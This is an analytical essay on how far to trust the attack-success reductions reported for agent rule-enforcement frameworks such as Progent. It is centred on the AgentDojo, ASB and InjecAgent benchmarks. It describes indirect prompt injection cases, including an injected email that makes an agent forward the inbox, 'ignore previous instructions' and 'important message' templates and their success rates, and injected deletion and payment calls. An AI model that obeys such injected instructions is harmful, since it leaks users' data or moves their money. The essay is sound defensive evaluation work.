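# How far to trust reported attack-success reductions for agent rule-enforcement frameworks

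## How rule enforcement works and how a benchmark scores an attack

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a user's request by calling tools. The model writes a tool call, a structured request to run a function with named arguments, such as one that sends an email. Software around the model runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer. Many results include text written by outsiders, such as emails, web pages or shared files. An attacker who plants instructions in that text can sometimes make the agent act for him. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, as opposed to direct injection, where the hostile text is in the user's prompt.

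Rule-enforcement frameworks sit outside the model and allow or block each tool call according to a written policy. The papers that introduce them usually report how often attacks succeed on a public benchmark without the framework and with it. The 2026 version of *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports a fall from 39.9% to 1.0%. How far to trust a number like that depends on who wrote the policy, what counted as a successful attack, what the attacker knew and how the benchmark scored the agent's usefulness.

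### One injected email

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, trace agents' vulnerability to prompt injection to the way they combine inputs. The developer's system prompt and the user's request are trusted and tool results are not, but all of them go into a single context, separated only by text markers. The model processes this context as one sequence, and nothing in it enforces a difference in privilege between the user's text and text from a third party.

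Shi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a five-step run. A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week". At step 1 the agent finds the email, which contains a request to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. At step 2 it looks up the user's Slack name, alice. At step 3 it reads the 20 latest emails, one of which contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. At step 4 the agent complies by issuing a `send_email` call with the attacker as recipient and the inbox as the body. At step 5 it posts the summary to Slack as planned, so the user gets what she asked for and may never notice the leak.

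### The same run under Progent

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names one tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a fixed recipient, a numerical limit or a text pattern. When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks that tool's forbid rules, then its allow rules, and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, Progent blocks the call. This check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

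At step 4 of the run the policy contains no rule that allows `send_email`, and the forwarding call therefore never runs. The agent receives an error message instead of a result, with the reason for the refusal, a suggestion to try other tools or arguments, and the user's original request. It can then carry on to step 5 and finish the summary. (A rule can also end the run on a violation or hand the decision to the user, but the error message is the default in the paper.)

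The harder part is getting a policy that fits. People can write a generic policy in advance, with rules that hold for every task, and Progent applies it first, so that no later rule can lift its prohibitions. But a generic policy loose enough for every possible request would leave `send_email` open, since some users do want emails sent. Progent therefore has a language model write a task-specific policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before any outside text has come in. Here that first policy allows a single search, because the request reveals nothing else about the job. The policy then has to change as the agent learns more:

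| Before step | Calls the policy allows | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the one email, by sender and subject | Initial policy |
| 2 | Also read recent emails, look up Slack details, send Slack messages | Widening, needs approval |
| 3 | As before, but Slack messages only to alice | Narrowing, automatic |
| 4 and 5 | As before | No change, provided the approver refuses any request to add `send_email` |

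Each update starts with a language model predicting whether the tool call could make a policy change necessary. The model doesn't receive the call's result at this step, so an injection in that result cannot influence the prediction. A model receives the result and drafts a new policy only if the prediction is yes. The attacker's text can then influence the new policy, and a manipulated model might well add `send_email` to the list.

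Progent guards against this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The solver looks for a call that the new policy P′ allows and the old policy P does not. If there is none, A(P′) ⊆ A(P), so the update is a narrowing (or no change) and Progent applies it at once. If there is one, the update is a widening and goes to the approver. A draft that replaces alice with bob as the permitted Slack recipient counts as a widening, even though it allows no more recipients than before, because messages to bob are new.

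The solver classifies both adding the Slack tools before step 2 and adding `send_email` before step 4 as widenings, and it cannot determine which one is harmful. Both proposals come from text the agent has just read. The approver has to tell them apart. It can be a person, a set of rules for particular tools, or a fixed setting that accepts or refuses everything. Refusing everything would stop this run at step 2, since the user's task needs the Slack tools. Accepting everything would let the attack through whenever the policy-writing model proposes the change the attacker wants. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of updates on the AgentDojo benchmark needed approval, which suggests that asking a person would be tolerable.

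Shi and colleagues prove that the framework has a property they call monotonic confinement, which means that the set of allowed calls cannot grow without approval. This guarantees less than the word "secure" might suggest, because it is relative to a given policy, and a policy that allowed every call would satisfy it without blocking anything. In their main experiments, Shi and colleagues used an approver that accepts everything, as a worst case. The property then puts no limit on growth, and the protection comes from the language model's choice of rules and the faithful enforcement of those rules.

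Their threat model also assumes an honest user request and an attacker who controls tool results but cannot alter the model or its system prompt. It excludes attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs and attacks that only change the agent's text output. The example run would allow such an attack because its Slack rule restricts the recipient but not the message body. An injected email could therefore plant a false statement in the summary without breaking any rule.

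### AgentDojo and its cases

A proof about enforcement doesn't establish how often attacks succeed on realistic tasks, so researchers use benchmarks to measure that. Progent's headline figure comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has four simulated environments, called suites: Workspace (email, calendar, cloud drive), Slack, Travel and Banking. Each suite has its own tools and dummy data that the tools read and change.

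A user task is a request in plain language, such as asking how many appointments there are today. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending a security code from the inbox to an outside address. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite, and each pair is one security case. It places the injected text in the output of tools that the user task requires, so the agent will normally come across it. After the run, one short program checks whether the agent completed the user task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Both rely mainly on the final state of the environment. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge as well.

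The multiplication explains the benchmark's size and its growth:

| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks, 2024 | Cases, 2024 | Injection tasks, v1.2.1 | Cases, v1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

The new Workspace goals, which concern mass data exfiltration, came from a US government offshoot of the code, described in the catalogue entry *agentdojo inspect*, and have since been added to the main version. The count of 14 Workspace goals is from Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the documentation of a re-implementation. It lists 20 Slack user tasks, but the original paper has 21, and the total of 949 uses 21. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the total as over 900.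 *SecPO* (2026) and *Render Before Reading* (2026), both recent papers on defences, still use version 1.2.1.

Results from the two versions are not directly comparable. Workspace's share of the cases rose from 38% in 2024 to 59% in the later version, so an average over all cases now depends mostly on how an agent handles email and files. Some suites are also much easier to attack than others. In the original experiments, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of Slack cases, about twice the average over the whole benchmark.

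Debenedetti and colleagues found that the tools needed for the user task were also sufficient for the attack in only 17% of the original cases. In the rest, a defence that allowed only the tools the user task needs would stop the attack without checking any tool arguments. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a crude version of this, in which the model picks its tools before reading any outside data, and attack success fell to 7.5%. Picking the tools is harder in the Progent example, where the list depends on an email the agent has yet to open. But Wang and colleagues find that existing benchmarks concentrate on tasks that the user's prompt specifies in full.

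AgentDojo inserts the attacker's goal into one of four fixed templates. One writes "TODO:" before the goal. Two tell the model to ignore its previous instructions, and one of these is borrowed from an earlier benchmark, InjecAgent. The fourth poses as an "important message" from the user, addresses the model by name, and asks it to do the attacker's task before returning to the original one. Success depends heavily on the wording. Against GPT-4o, the "important message" succeeded in 47.7% of cases, and the other three in about 4% to 6% each. Addressing the model by the wrong name roughly halved that 47.7% rate, and choosing the best of the four templates for each case raised it by about ten points. Papers that report a static attack on AgentDojo often use only the "important message", as *SecPO* does.

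### ASB and InjecAgent

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covers more types of attack, including direct injection and poisoned memory. It has ten agents in ten scenarios, from IT management to investment, with 50 agent tasks, 20 ordinary tools and 400 attack tools. The attacker can add tools to the agent's toolkit, and the injected text, which follows one of five templates, is an instruction to use one of these tools. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool, and a user task counts as complete if the agent uses every tool the task requires. A policy that allowed only the tools a task needs would therefore block the attacker's tools by name. With no defence, indirect injection succeeded in 27.6% of cases on average across 13 models, from 4.8% for Mixtral-8x7B to 62.5% for GPT-4o.

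*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is an older and simpler benchmark, with 1,054 test cases made by combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. Of the instructions, 30 do direct harm, such as unlocking a front door, and 32 steal data and email it out. The agent does not run in an environment. Each test starts as if the agent had already made the right tool call, gives it a prepared response containing the attack, and checks what it does next. For data theft, GPT-4 simulates the stolen data so that the test can continue to the sending step. In the base setting, the response contains the attacker's instruction with nothing added, and GPT-4, prompted to reason before acting, followed it 24% of the time. The rate rose to 47% in an "enhanced" setting, which adds a fixed line before the instruction telling the model to ignore everything that came earlier. Both figures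 are "ASR-valid", which leaves out malformed responses. If four out of ten responses were malformed and two of the other six followed the attacker, ASR-valid would be 33%, while "ASR-all", the rate over all ten, would be 20%.

### Three metrics and ten cases

Debenedetti and colleagues define three measures for AgentDojo, and papers on rule-enforcement frameworks generally report all or some of them:

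- Attack success rate (ASR) = security cases in which the attacker reaches his goal ÷ all security cases
- Benign utility = user tasks the agent completes with no attack present ÷ all user tasks
- Utility under attack = security cases in which the agent completes the user task despite the injection ÷ all security cases

AgentDojo measures benign utility over 97 user tasks and the other two metrics over hundreds of pairs of user and injection tasks. The invented table below pairs five user tasks (A to E) with two injection tasks (X and Y), which makes ten security cases.

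| Case | User task | Injection task | User task completed, no attack | User task completed, under attack | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | A | Y | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | B | X | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | B | Y | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | C | X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | C | Y | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7 | D | X | No | No | No |
| 8 | D | Y | No | No | No |
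| 9 | E | X | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10 | E | Y | Yes | Yes | No |

The attacker reaches his goal in cases 1, 4, 5 and 9, so ASR is 4/10, or 40%. Without an attack, the agent completes every user task except D, so benign utility is 4/5, or 80%. Under attack, it completes the user task in cases 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 10, so utility under attack is 6/10, or 60%.

In cases 1 and 5, as in the forwarded inbox example, the agent completes the user's task and also carries out the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack as requiring no adversarial side effects. On that reading, cases 1 and 5 don't count and utility under attack is 40%. In cases 7 and 8, the attack fails on an agent that could not do the user's task anyway, yet these cases count in the defence's favour as much as any other failed attack. An agent that did nothing would have an ASR of 0%, so ASR means little without the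 two utility figures. Those figures also have flaws. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found AgentDojo cases where the injected text overwrites information that the user task depends on.

ASR also depends on how many attempts each case allows. *Render Before Reading* tries seven templates on each of 130 pairs and counts a pair as broken if any template works. The resulting rate is at least as high as the best single template's rate on the same pairs.

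A benchmark ASR measures how often one attack method succeeds against one agent on a finite list of cases. On 949 cases, an ASR of 1% means nine or ten successful attacks. The cases are not fully independent, because all 949 are built from 35 attacker goals. A single rule that blocks email to strangers can decide 40 Workspace cases for every goal that requires such an email. The AgentDojo paper reports an ASR of 47.7% for GPT-4o, with a margin of error of 3.9 points either side. The formula for that margin assumes independent trials, so the margin is probably too narrow as a guide to other goals. No such margin accounts for new attacks, and the AgentDojo paper warned in 2024 that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that thwarts any specific attack. AgentDojo was therefore intended as a framework to which others would add attacks aimed at each new defence.

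## The published reductions, their baselines and their reproduction

Progent's paper has versions dated April 2025, August 2025 and 2026, and its figures changed across them. The table gives the AgentDojo and ASB results from the first and last versions.

| Version | Benchmark | Undefended ASR | ASR with Progent | Source of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AgentDojo | 41.2% | 2.2% | Language model, updates accepted automatically |
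| April 2025 | ASB | 70.3% | 7.3% | Language model |
| April 2025 | ASB | 70.3% | 0% | People |
| 2026 | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Language model, every widening accepted |
| 2026 | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 0% | Language model, with a person reviewing the first policy and every widening |
| 2026 | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Language model |
| 2026 | ASB | 70.3% | 0% | People |

In April 2025 Shi and colleagues also tested AgentPoison, an attack that plants instructions in an agent's knowledge base. The agent answers questions about electronic health records, and the attacker wants it to call `DeleteDB`, a tool that erases the database. With a hand-written rule that forbids `DeleteDB`, ASR falls to 0%. Since the attacker's goal is that one call, forbidding it stops the attack by definition. The result confirms that Progent enforces its rules, but it doesn't show whether Progent stops attacks that use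 tools the user needs. The 2026 version no longer includes AgentPoison.

The zeros on ASB have a similar explanation, because rules that omit the attacker's tool stop every attack there. Rules written by a language model let some attacks through, and Shi and colleagues trace most of these to attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resemble those of legitimate ones. They doubt that even a person could tell such tools apart without knowing beforehand which ones to trust, knowledge that the hand-written rules contain.

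The abstract of the August 2025 version claims that Progent reduces attack success rates to 0%. In the April 2025 and 2026 versions, Progent reaches 0% only where people write the rules or review the ones the model writes. The August claim therefore doesn't show that the automatic system improved from 2.2% to 0% in four months.

### From 2.2% to 1.0%

The most visible changes in the 2026 version are the new solver and approver. They cannot explain the lower ASR on AgentDojo, because the approver in the headline experiment accepts every widening.

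The source of the policy may also have changed. The April introduction attributes the 2.2% to both hand-written and model-written rules, but a later passage in that version describes the same result as fully autonomous. The 2026 experiment uses no hand-written restrictions on sensitive tools. Their absence should weaken the defence, if it has any effect, yet ASR went down.

Another change is in the cases. The 2026 version leaves out two of Travel's injection tasks and rescores one Slack task by hand. April's results by suite suggest how much the Travel exclusion could matter. The percentages in the April tables correspond to whole numbers of cases in the 629-case version of AgentDojo, which gives these counts:

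| Suite | Cases | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 144 | 66 (45.8%) | 4 (2.8%) |
| Slack | 105 | 84 (80.0%) | 1 (1.0%) |
| Travel | 140 | 40 (28.6%) | 8 (5.7%) |
| Workspace | 240 | 69 (28.8%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Total | 629 | 259 (41.2%) | 14 (2.2%) |

Travel accounts for eight of the 14 attacks that got past Progent. Dropping two injection tasks removes 40 Travel cases and leaves 589 overall. If all eight successes belonged to the dropped tasks, the April run's ASR would fall from 2.2% to 1.0% (6 in 589) with no change to the defence. This is only a possibility, because the April tables don't break the results down by injection task and the 2026 experiments may have used a different version of the benchmark.

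On ASB, the undefended rate is 70.3% in both versions, but the defended rate falls from 7.3% to 3.9%. The April experiment used five injection templates, and the automatic version of Progent let through 6.75% to 7.75% of attacks with each, so the wording of the injection made little difference there. Shi and colleagues do not isolate a cause for the drop to 3.9%.

Whether the 2026 figures are an improvement on AgentDojo also depends on how you measure the reduction. ASR falls by about 39 percentage points in both versions, but the share of originally successful attacks that still succeed against Progent is 5.4% in the April version and 2.5% in the 2026 version. This share is usually more informative for someone choosing a defence, because the percentage-point drop mostly reflects how vulnerable the agent was to begin with.

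### The choice of configuration

Shi and colleagues' headline figures are also the best of several results. In April, they tested six language models as policy writers for the same GPT-4o agent. When the policy could change during the run, GPT-4o gave the lowest attack-success rate, the headline 2.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 2.9%, o3-mini 6.7% and GPT-4o-mini 8.1%. For the two open-weight models, the suite results work out to about 14% with Qwen2.5-72B and 19% with Llama-3.3-70B. In the 2026 version, the rate stays below 5% with every policy-writing model tested, and the best model gives the headline 1%.

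The weaker models did badly because of the updates. When Llama's first policy stayed fixed for the whole run, ASR was 2.1%, slightly below the published headline figure. Letting the same model revise its policy after reading tool results raised successful attacks from 13 to 122. But with GPT-4o, updates cut successful attacks from 24 to 14, entirely because those in Banking fell from 14 to 4. Progent's ASR on AgentDojo therefore ranges from about 2% to 19%, depending on two settings that the abstract doesn't mention.

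The undefended rate depends even more on the choice of agent model. In the April tests, attacks on undefended Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 7.2% of cases. That is lower than the 8.4% Shi and colleagues measured for GPT-4o protected by AgentDojo's tool filter, which limits the agent to tools picked in advance. Progent lowered Claude's rate to 1.0%, a large relative reduction, but this prevented only 39 successful attacks, compared with 245 on GPT-4o. Someone deploying a model that already resists these injections should expect a smaller absolute benefit, at least against the attacks in the benchmark.

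The 2026 version also moves the AgentDojo tasks to tool servers that ordinary agent software can use, and tests Progent with LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenHands. ASR is around 1% with each. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on AgentDojo's own agent code. The user tasks and attack tasks are unchanged, though, so the new results aren't evidence about other attacks.

### What other frameworks report

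Several other frameworks reportedly stop nearly all attacks in AgentDojo. CaMeL, whose lead author Edoardo Debenedetti also led the work on AgentDojo, derives the program's control and data flow from the trusted user request, so outside text cannot change which steps the agent takes. Shi and colleagues object that this requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and reduces utility. FIDES, introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), requires someone to label the data sources first. It then attaches confidentiality and integrity labels to data and tracks them as the agent works, and fixed policies determine which data may reach which tool.

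DRIFT is closer to Progent in that a language model writes the policy. It has no solver to check policy changes, but it adds an injection isolator that targets hostile text in tool results. DRIFT's figures therefore measure two kinds of defence together, and readers cannot tell from a low ASR how much the rules contributed.

These systems don't all report the same quantity. The FIDES abstract says that the system broadens the range of AgentDojo tasks an agent can complete securely, but doesn't report a reduction in ASR. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a "secure utility rate" of 61.9% on AgentDojo for its system, PFI. This rate is the share of user tasks that the agent completes while remaining secure against attacks. The undefended agent completes 81.4% of the tasks but has the lowest secure utility rate of the systems compared, because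 attacks succeed in many of the runs it completes. The two percentages match 60 and 79 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which suggests that they were calculated per user task rather than per security case.

The 38.1% left over from PFI's 61.9% includes tasks the agent simply failed, as well as successful attacks. The measure counts data injection, where the attacker supplies false data, alongside injected instructions. An ASR comparable to Progent's 1.0% cannot be calculated from the published rate.

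Two listings on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, give figures for DRIFT in the usual form. *Secure LLM Agent Task Completion on AgentDojo* lists both DRIFT and Progent, and *Prompt Injection Defense Evaluation on AgentDojo without attack* adds a rate with no defense. These figures are second-hand and deserve less trust than the tables in a system's own paper. The table below lists them with Progent's published results, all for AgentDojo.

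| System | Reported by | Agent model | Undefended ASR | Defended ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, April 2025 | Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 41.2% | 2.2% |
| Progent, April 2025 | Shi and colleagues | o3-mini | 34.2% | 3.5% |
| Progent, April 2025 | Shi and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.2% | 1.0% |
| Progent, 2026 | Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent, 2026 | Shi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
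| Progent, 2026 | Shi and colleagues | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| DRIFT | Wizwand | GPT-4o | – | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Wizwand | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% (probable match) | 1.4% |
| Progent | Wizwand | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% (probable match) | 9.4% |

A language model writes the policy in every row. Meta-SecAlign-70B has a low baseline because its developers trained it to resist prompt injection. The 30.7% baseline comes from Wizwand's second listing, which doesn't name the agent model. That listing's figures for DRIFT match the GPT-4o-mini results in the first listing, so the baseline is probably for GPT-4o-mini too.

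The two decimals in the listing (1.66% for DRIFT) make the comparison between DRIFT and Progent on GPT-4o look much stronger than it is. Progent's row matches April's table on ASR and both utility measures, so it is most likely copied from the published result and not a new run. A gap of 0.6 points on 629 cases is three or four attacks. If the cases are treated as independent, Progent's 14 successes give a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 3.7%, which includes DRIFT's rate. With its 2026 figure of 1.0%, Progent would have the lower rate.

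The gap is larger in the GPT-4o-mini rows, 1.4% for DRIFT against 9.4% for Progent. The April paper uses GPT-4o-mini only as a policy writer, never as the agent, so the 9.4% probably comes from somebody else's run. If GPT-4o-mini also wrote the policy in that run, a rate of about 9.4% is to be expected, because Shi and colleagues got 8.1% with it as policy writer. The 9.4% would then be evidence that Progent needs a capable policy writer, more than that DRIFT's design is better in general.

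### One model, several baselines

The ASR reported for undefended GPT-4o on AgentDojo varies between sources, though it should be a stable baseline. It is 39.9% in Progent's 2026 version, 41.2% in the April version, 47.7% in Debenedetti and colleagues' results, and 57.7% in another published setup. A defense that brings ASR down to 1% therefore lowers it by about 39 percentage points from the lowest baseline and almost 57 from the highest, although the defended agent is equally exposed in both cases.

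The way a paper averages its results can change the reported attack-success rate by several points. Weighting April's undefended suite results by the number of cases gives the published 41.2%. A plain average of the four suites gives 45.8%, because Slack, where attacks succeed most often, then counts as much as Workspace. Weighting by the 949 cases of AgentDojo v1.2.1 gives 37.0%, if the newer Workspace attacks succeed as often as the old ones. Progent's 2.2% becomes 2.5% with the plain average and 1.6% with the v1.2.1 weights.

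The attack template can move the baseline further. Using the best template for each case would bring Debenedetti and colleagues' 47.7% close to the 57.7% reported elsewhere, while using any of the three weaker ones would reduce it to only a few per cent. Wizwand's listings omit the template, so a reader cannot tell whether two rows are based on the same attack. "GPT-4o" is also imprecise, since OpenAI released several snapshots under that name. The April tables specify the August 2024 snapshot.

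Whether a defence appears to help can depend on the setup. Spotlighting marks tool results with special delimiters and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. Shi and colleagues found that it lowered ASR on GPT-4o from 41.2% to 23.9%. In Wizwand's second listing, it has an ASR of 41.8%, against 30.7% for the undefended agent. The delimiters may backfire on the weaker model, or the listing's two figures may come from different papers with different setups, which would make the comparison meaningless. Settling this would require rerunning both conditions in one setup.

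For this reason, the most reliable comparison in a defence paper is usually between its own undefended and defended runs, and it requires both runs to use the same model snapshot, cases and attack. Comparing defended rates across papers adds all the differences described above, which at rates of 1% or 2% can easily exceed the difference between the defences.

### Zero without a policy

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar et al., October 2025) shows how little a very low ASR reveals about a defence. It tested a simple sanitizer that cleans each tool result before the agent reads it, with no policy on tool calls. With GPT-4o, the sanitizer reduced ASR on AgentDojo to 0%.

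The sanitizer has a lower ASR than Progent's automatic version and the same ASR as Progent with a human approver, but that doesn't mean it offers the same protection, because the two defences fail under different conditions. A sanitizer has to recognise hostile text, and if an instruction gets past it, nothing restricts what the agent does next. A policy still applies after the model has followed an injected instruction, but it cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. AgentDojo's standard attack seldom creates either condition. Its fixed, conspicuous template is easy for a sanitizer to recognise, and most of its attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so a policy can block them.

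The benchmark cannot rank two defences once both have reached zero, however different they are. A measured zero also does not establish that the underlying rate is zero. If the cases were independent, no successes in 629 attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, and no successes in 949 with up to about 0.3%. Those limits apply only to further attacks of the same kind. *Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents* describes a filter with a static ASR of 0% that let through 28% of attacks once the attacker could optimise the injected text against it.

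AgentDojo is useful for identifying weak defences. A defence that still lets through a tenth of the benchmark's standard attacks, as some of the older ones do, is weak against attacks that anyone can copy from a public repository. An ASR of 0% rules out that weakness. Among frameworks at 2%, 1% and 0%, however, differences in ASR are of very little help in choosing which one to deploy.

### Reruns and a matched comparison

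Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce some earlier results, so for those they reprinted the published figures. This is reasonable, and better than publishing a poor run of another team's system as if it were that system's real performance. But the comparison then mixes results from different setups, so the problem of unequal baselines recurs within a single table. The failed reproductions also suggest that a published ASR can depend on details of code, prompts or model access that another team cannot easily recover.

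*Bounded Agents* (August 2026) avoids the mixture. It ran Progent's code, with manual policies, alongside a system of its own. Both had an ASR of 0% and similar utility. Progent's 0% is fairly credible because the developers of a rival system reported it and had little reason to make Progent look good. I would be more careful about the similar utility, because whoever sets up such a comparison knows one system far better than the other, and utility under a manual policy depends on how well the rules fit the tasks.

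The result supports the claim that Progent's enforcement works when people supply suitable rules. It does not reproduce the 2.2% or the 1.0%, because both figures depend on rules that a language model wrote and nobody reviewed. An independent reproduction from June 2026 did not repeat the GPT-4o headline experiment either, because it used an open-weight model as the agent and focused on adaptive attacks.

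## How the policies were written and what their authors knew of the test

The policies behind Progent's figures came from four sources. People wrote some by hand for the benchmark's tools. In the other experiments, a language model wrote the policy from the user's request. In some of these, the model also revised the policy during the run, and in others a simulated human reviewer corrected its proposals.

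| Source of the policy | ASR with Progent |
|---|---|
| People, for the benchmark's tools | 0% on ASB (both versions), 0% against AgentPoison (April 2025) |
| Language model, from the request alone | 3.8% (April 2025) and 2.5% (2026) on AgentDojo |
| Language model, with every revision accepted | 2.2% (April 2025) and 1.0% (2026) on AgentDojo |
| Language model, corrected by a simulated reviewer | 0% on AgentDojo (2026) |

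For the April results on AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues wrote part of the policies by hand, allowing read-only tools that the agent often uses to gather information. Rules that only permit calls cannot stop an attack, so the 2.2% is due to the model-written part.

Bagdasaryan (2025) writes in *Contextual Agent Security* that hand-written rules and user confirmation were good enough when software could act only in a few limited contexts. Agents work in many contexts, so Progent has a language model write rules for each request. But people write the prompt that tells the model how to write them, so their knowledge of the test can influence these rules as well as hand-written ones.

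### When a zero follows from the policy

You can derive the zeros in the table's first row without running an agent. Let A(P) again be the set of calls that policy P allows, and let G be the set of calls that count as a successful attack. If the two sets share no calls (A(P) ∩ G = ∅), then ASR is 0% for any agent and any injected text, provided the enforcement code works. The hand-written policies for ASB and for the health-records agent both meet this condition.

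In one respect this is better evidence than a measured 1.0%, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker phrases the injection or which model runs the agent. Running the experiment also reveals side effects. For example, when Progent refused the `DeleteDB` call, the health-records agent rewrote its code and then did the user's task.

However, the derivation covers only the calls in G. Shi and colleagues went a little beyond the benchmark's goal by also forbidding `SQLInterpreter`, a tool that runs arbitrary database queries and could delete data by another route. They argue that ordinary users of this agent need neither tool. In a hospital whose staff need free-form queries, someone would have to write a narrower rule, and whether attack success stayed at zero would depend on how good that rule was.

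The system in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) blocked attacks more reliably when its prohibitions closely matched the attacker's goal. It can forbid combinations of actions, such as reading confidential documents and then sending a message outside the organisation. To remove the model's behaviour from the test, Muruaga inserted the benchmark's own attack call after the agent's first legitimate tool call. The success rate of data theft on AgentDojo fell from between 75% and 100% to 0% in all four suites, and the system blocked all 544 data-theft cases in InjecAgent. Against other goals, the system relied on a looser check that compares each action with the session's declared purpose. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation.

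Muruaga also proves that no sequence of permitted actions leads to a prohibited outcome, provided the list of prohibited combinations is complete. Somebody has to write that list, and no proof about enforcement can show that it is complete.

### The approver in the 2026 experiments

The 2026 version of Progent compares four ways of handling changes to a model-written policy. ASR on AgentDojo is 2.5% with the initial policy only, 1.0% with automatic approval (the headline setting), and 0% with manual approval. Under the fourth, automatic denial, changes can narrow what the policy allows but not widen it, so the agent can never make a call that the initial policy forbids.

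Accepting every widening is safer than never updating the policy, because updates also narrow it, and on this benchmark the narrowings evidently stopped more attacks than the widenings let through. April's gain in Banking arose because some requests there don't specify whom to pay, which made the first policy too broad. Automatically denying widenings keeps the narrowings, though perhaps not all of them, because a single draft can both restrict payments to one recipient and add a new tool. The solver classifies that draft as a widening, and if the approver refuses it as a whole, the useful restriction is lost.

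No person took part as the manual approver. Shi and colleagues assumed a user with strong security awareness, who behaves in two ways:

- She never grants unrestricted access to a highly sensitive tool, such as `send_money` with no limit on the recipient.
- She rejects any change that adds a malicious address to the list of permitted recipients.

A careful person could follow the first rule without knowing anything about the attack, but to follow the second she has to know which addresses are malicious. In a benchmark, the injection task contains the attacker's address. A real user would see only a request to allow payments to some account number. She might recognise her landlord's account, or compare the number with an earlier bill. If the payee is new, she may have seen the number only on the current bill, where an attacker can put a false one.

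The 0% therefore applies only to a reviewer who makes no mistakes about addresses. No attack succeeded with permissions that such a reviewer would have accepted, so the attacks that succeeded under automatic approval apparently needed either an overly broad rule or a widening of permissions that the reviewer would have refused.

The reviewer's skill also has a limited effect on ASR in these cases. If she wrongly accepted a share r of the dangerous permissions, ASR would be roughly r × 1.0%, so accepting all of them would return it to the headline figure. Her skill would matter much more if attackers wrote their injections to get permissions widened, as they do in tests where attackers know the defence.

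### A recipient list for the Banking suite

An invented policy for AgentDojo's Banking suite shows how a perfect score can depend on which tasks the policy's author has seen. Suppose the author has read three user tasks (paying a bill, summarising spending and updating the rent) and one injection task, which asks for a payment to an account whose number begins with US133. The three user tasks are real Banking tasks that *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) used in a small experiment. The policy lets the agent read everything, send money to the electricity company's and the landlord's accounts, and change scheduled payments to the landlord.

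Suppose also that the agent obeys every injection it reads. This assumption is pessimistic but plausible. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, the injection reached the undefended agent in four of six runs, and the agent paid the attacker in all four.

On the visible tasks, the policy has an ASR of 0/3 and a benign utility of 3/3. A second person, who hasn't seen the policy, then adds one user task and one injection task. The user task is to pay a plumber's first invoice. In the injection task, a landlord hides an instruction in a document to send him an extra month's rent.

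| User task | Completed with no attack | Known attack: pay the US133 account | New attack: pay the landlord extra rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the electricity bill | Yes | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Summarise spending | Yes | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Update the rent | Yes | Blocked | Succeeds |
| Pay the plumber (new) | No, payee not on the list | Blocked | Succeeds |

With the same policy and enforcement code, the attack success rate rises from 0% to 50% (4/8) and benign utility falls from 100% to 75% (3/4). I chose the new attack to exploit a gap in the list that the first three cases could not have revealed, so the 50% is not an estimate of any wider rate.

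*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a real allow-list of this kind on 20 Banking pairs with two recent models. The list contained known payees and deliberately left out an attacker account that resembled one of them. The attack failed every time even without a defence, so the list had no successful attacks to prevent. Its only measured effect was to reduce utility by blocking a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

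Task-specific policies avoid part of the problem. In a case from *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), a user asks for her total spending in March 2022, and a note in a transaction record tells the agent to make a payment. The undefended agent pays. With the paper's defence, the policy for that request doesn't include `send_money`, so the payment fails. Nobody needs to know the attacker's account number for this to work, and an attempt to pay the extra rent would fail the same way.

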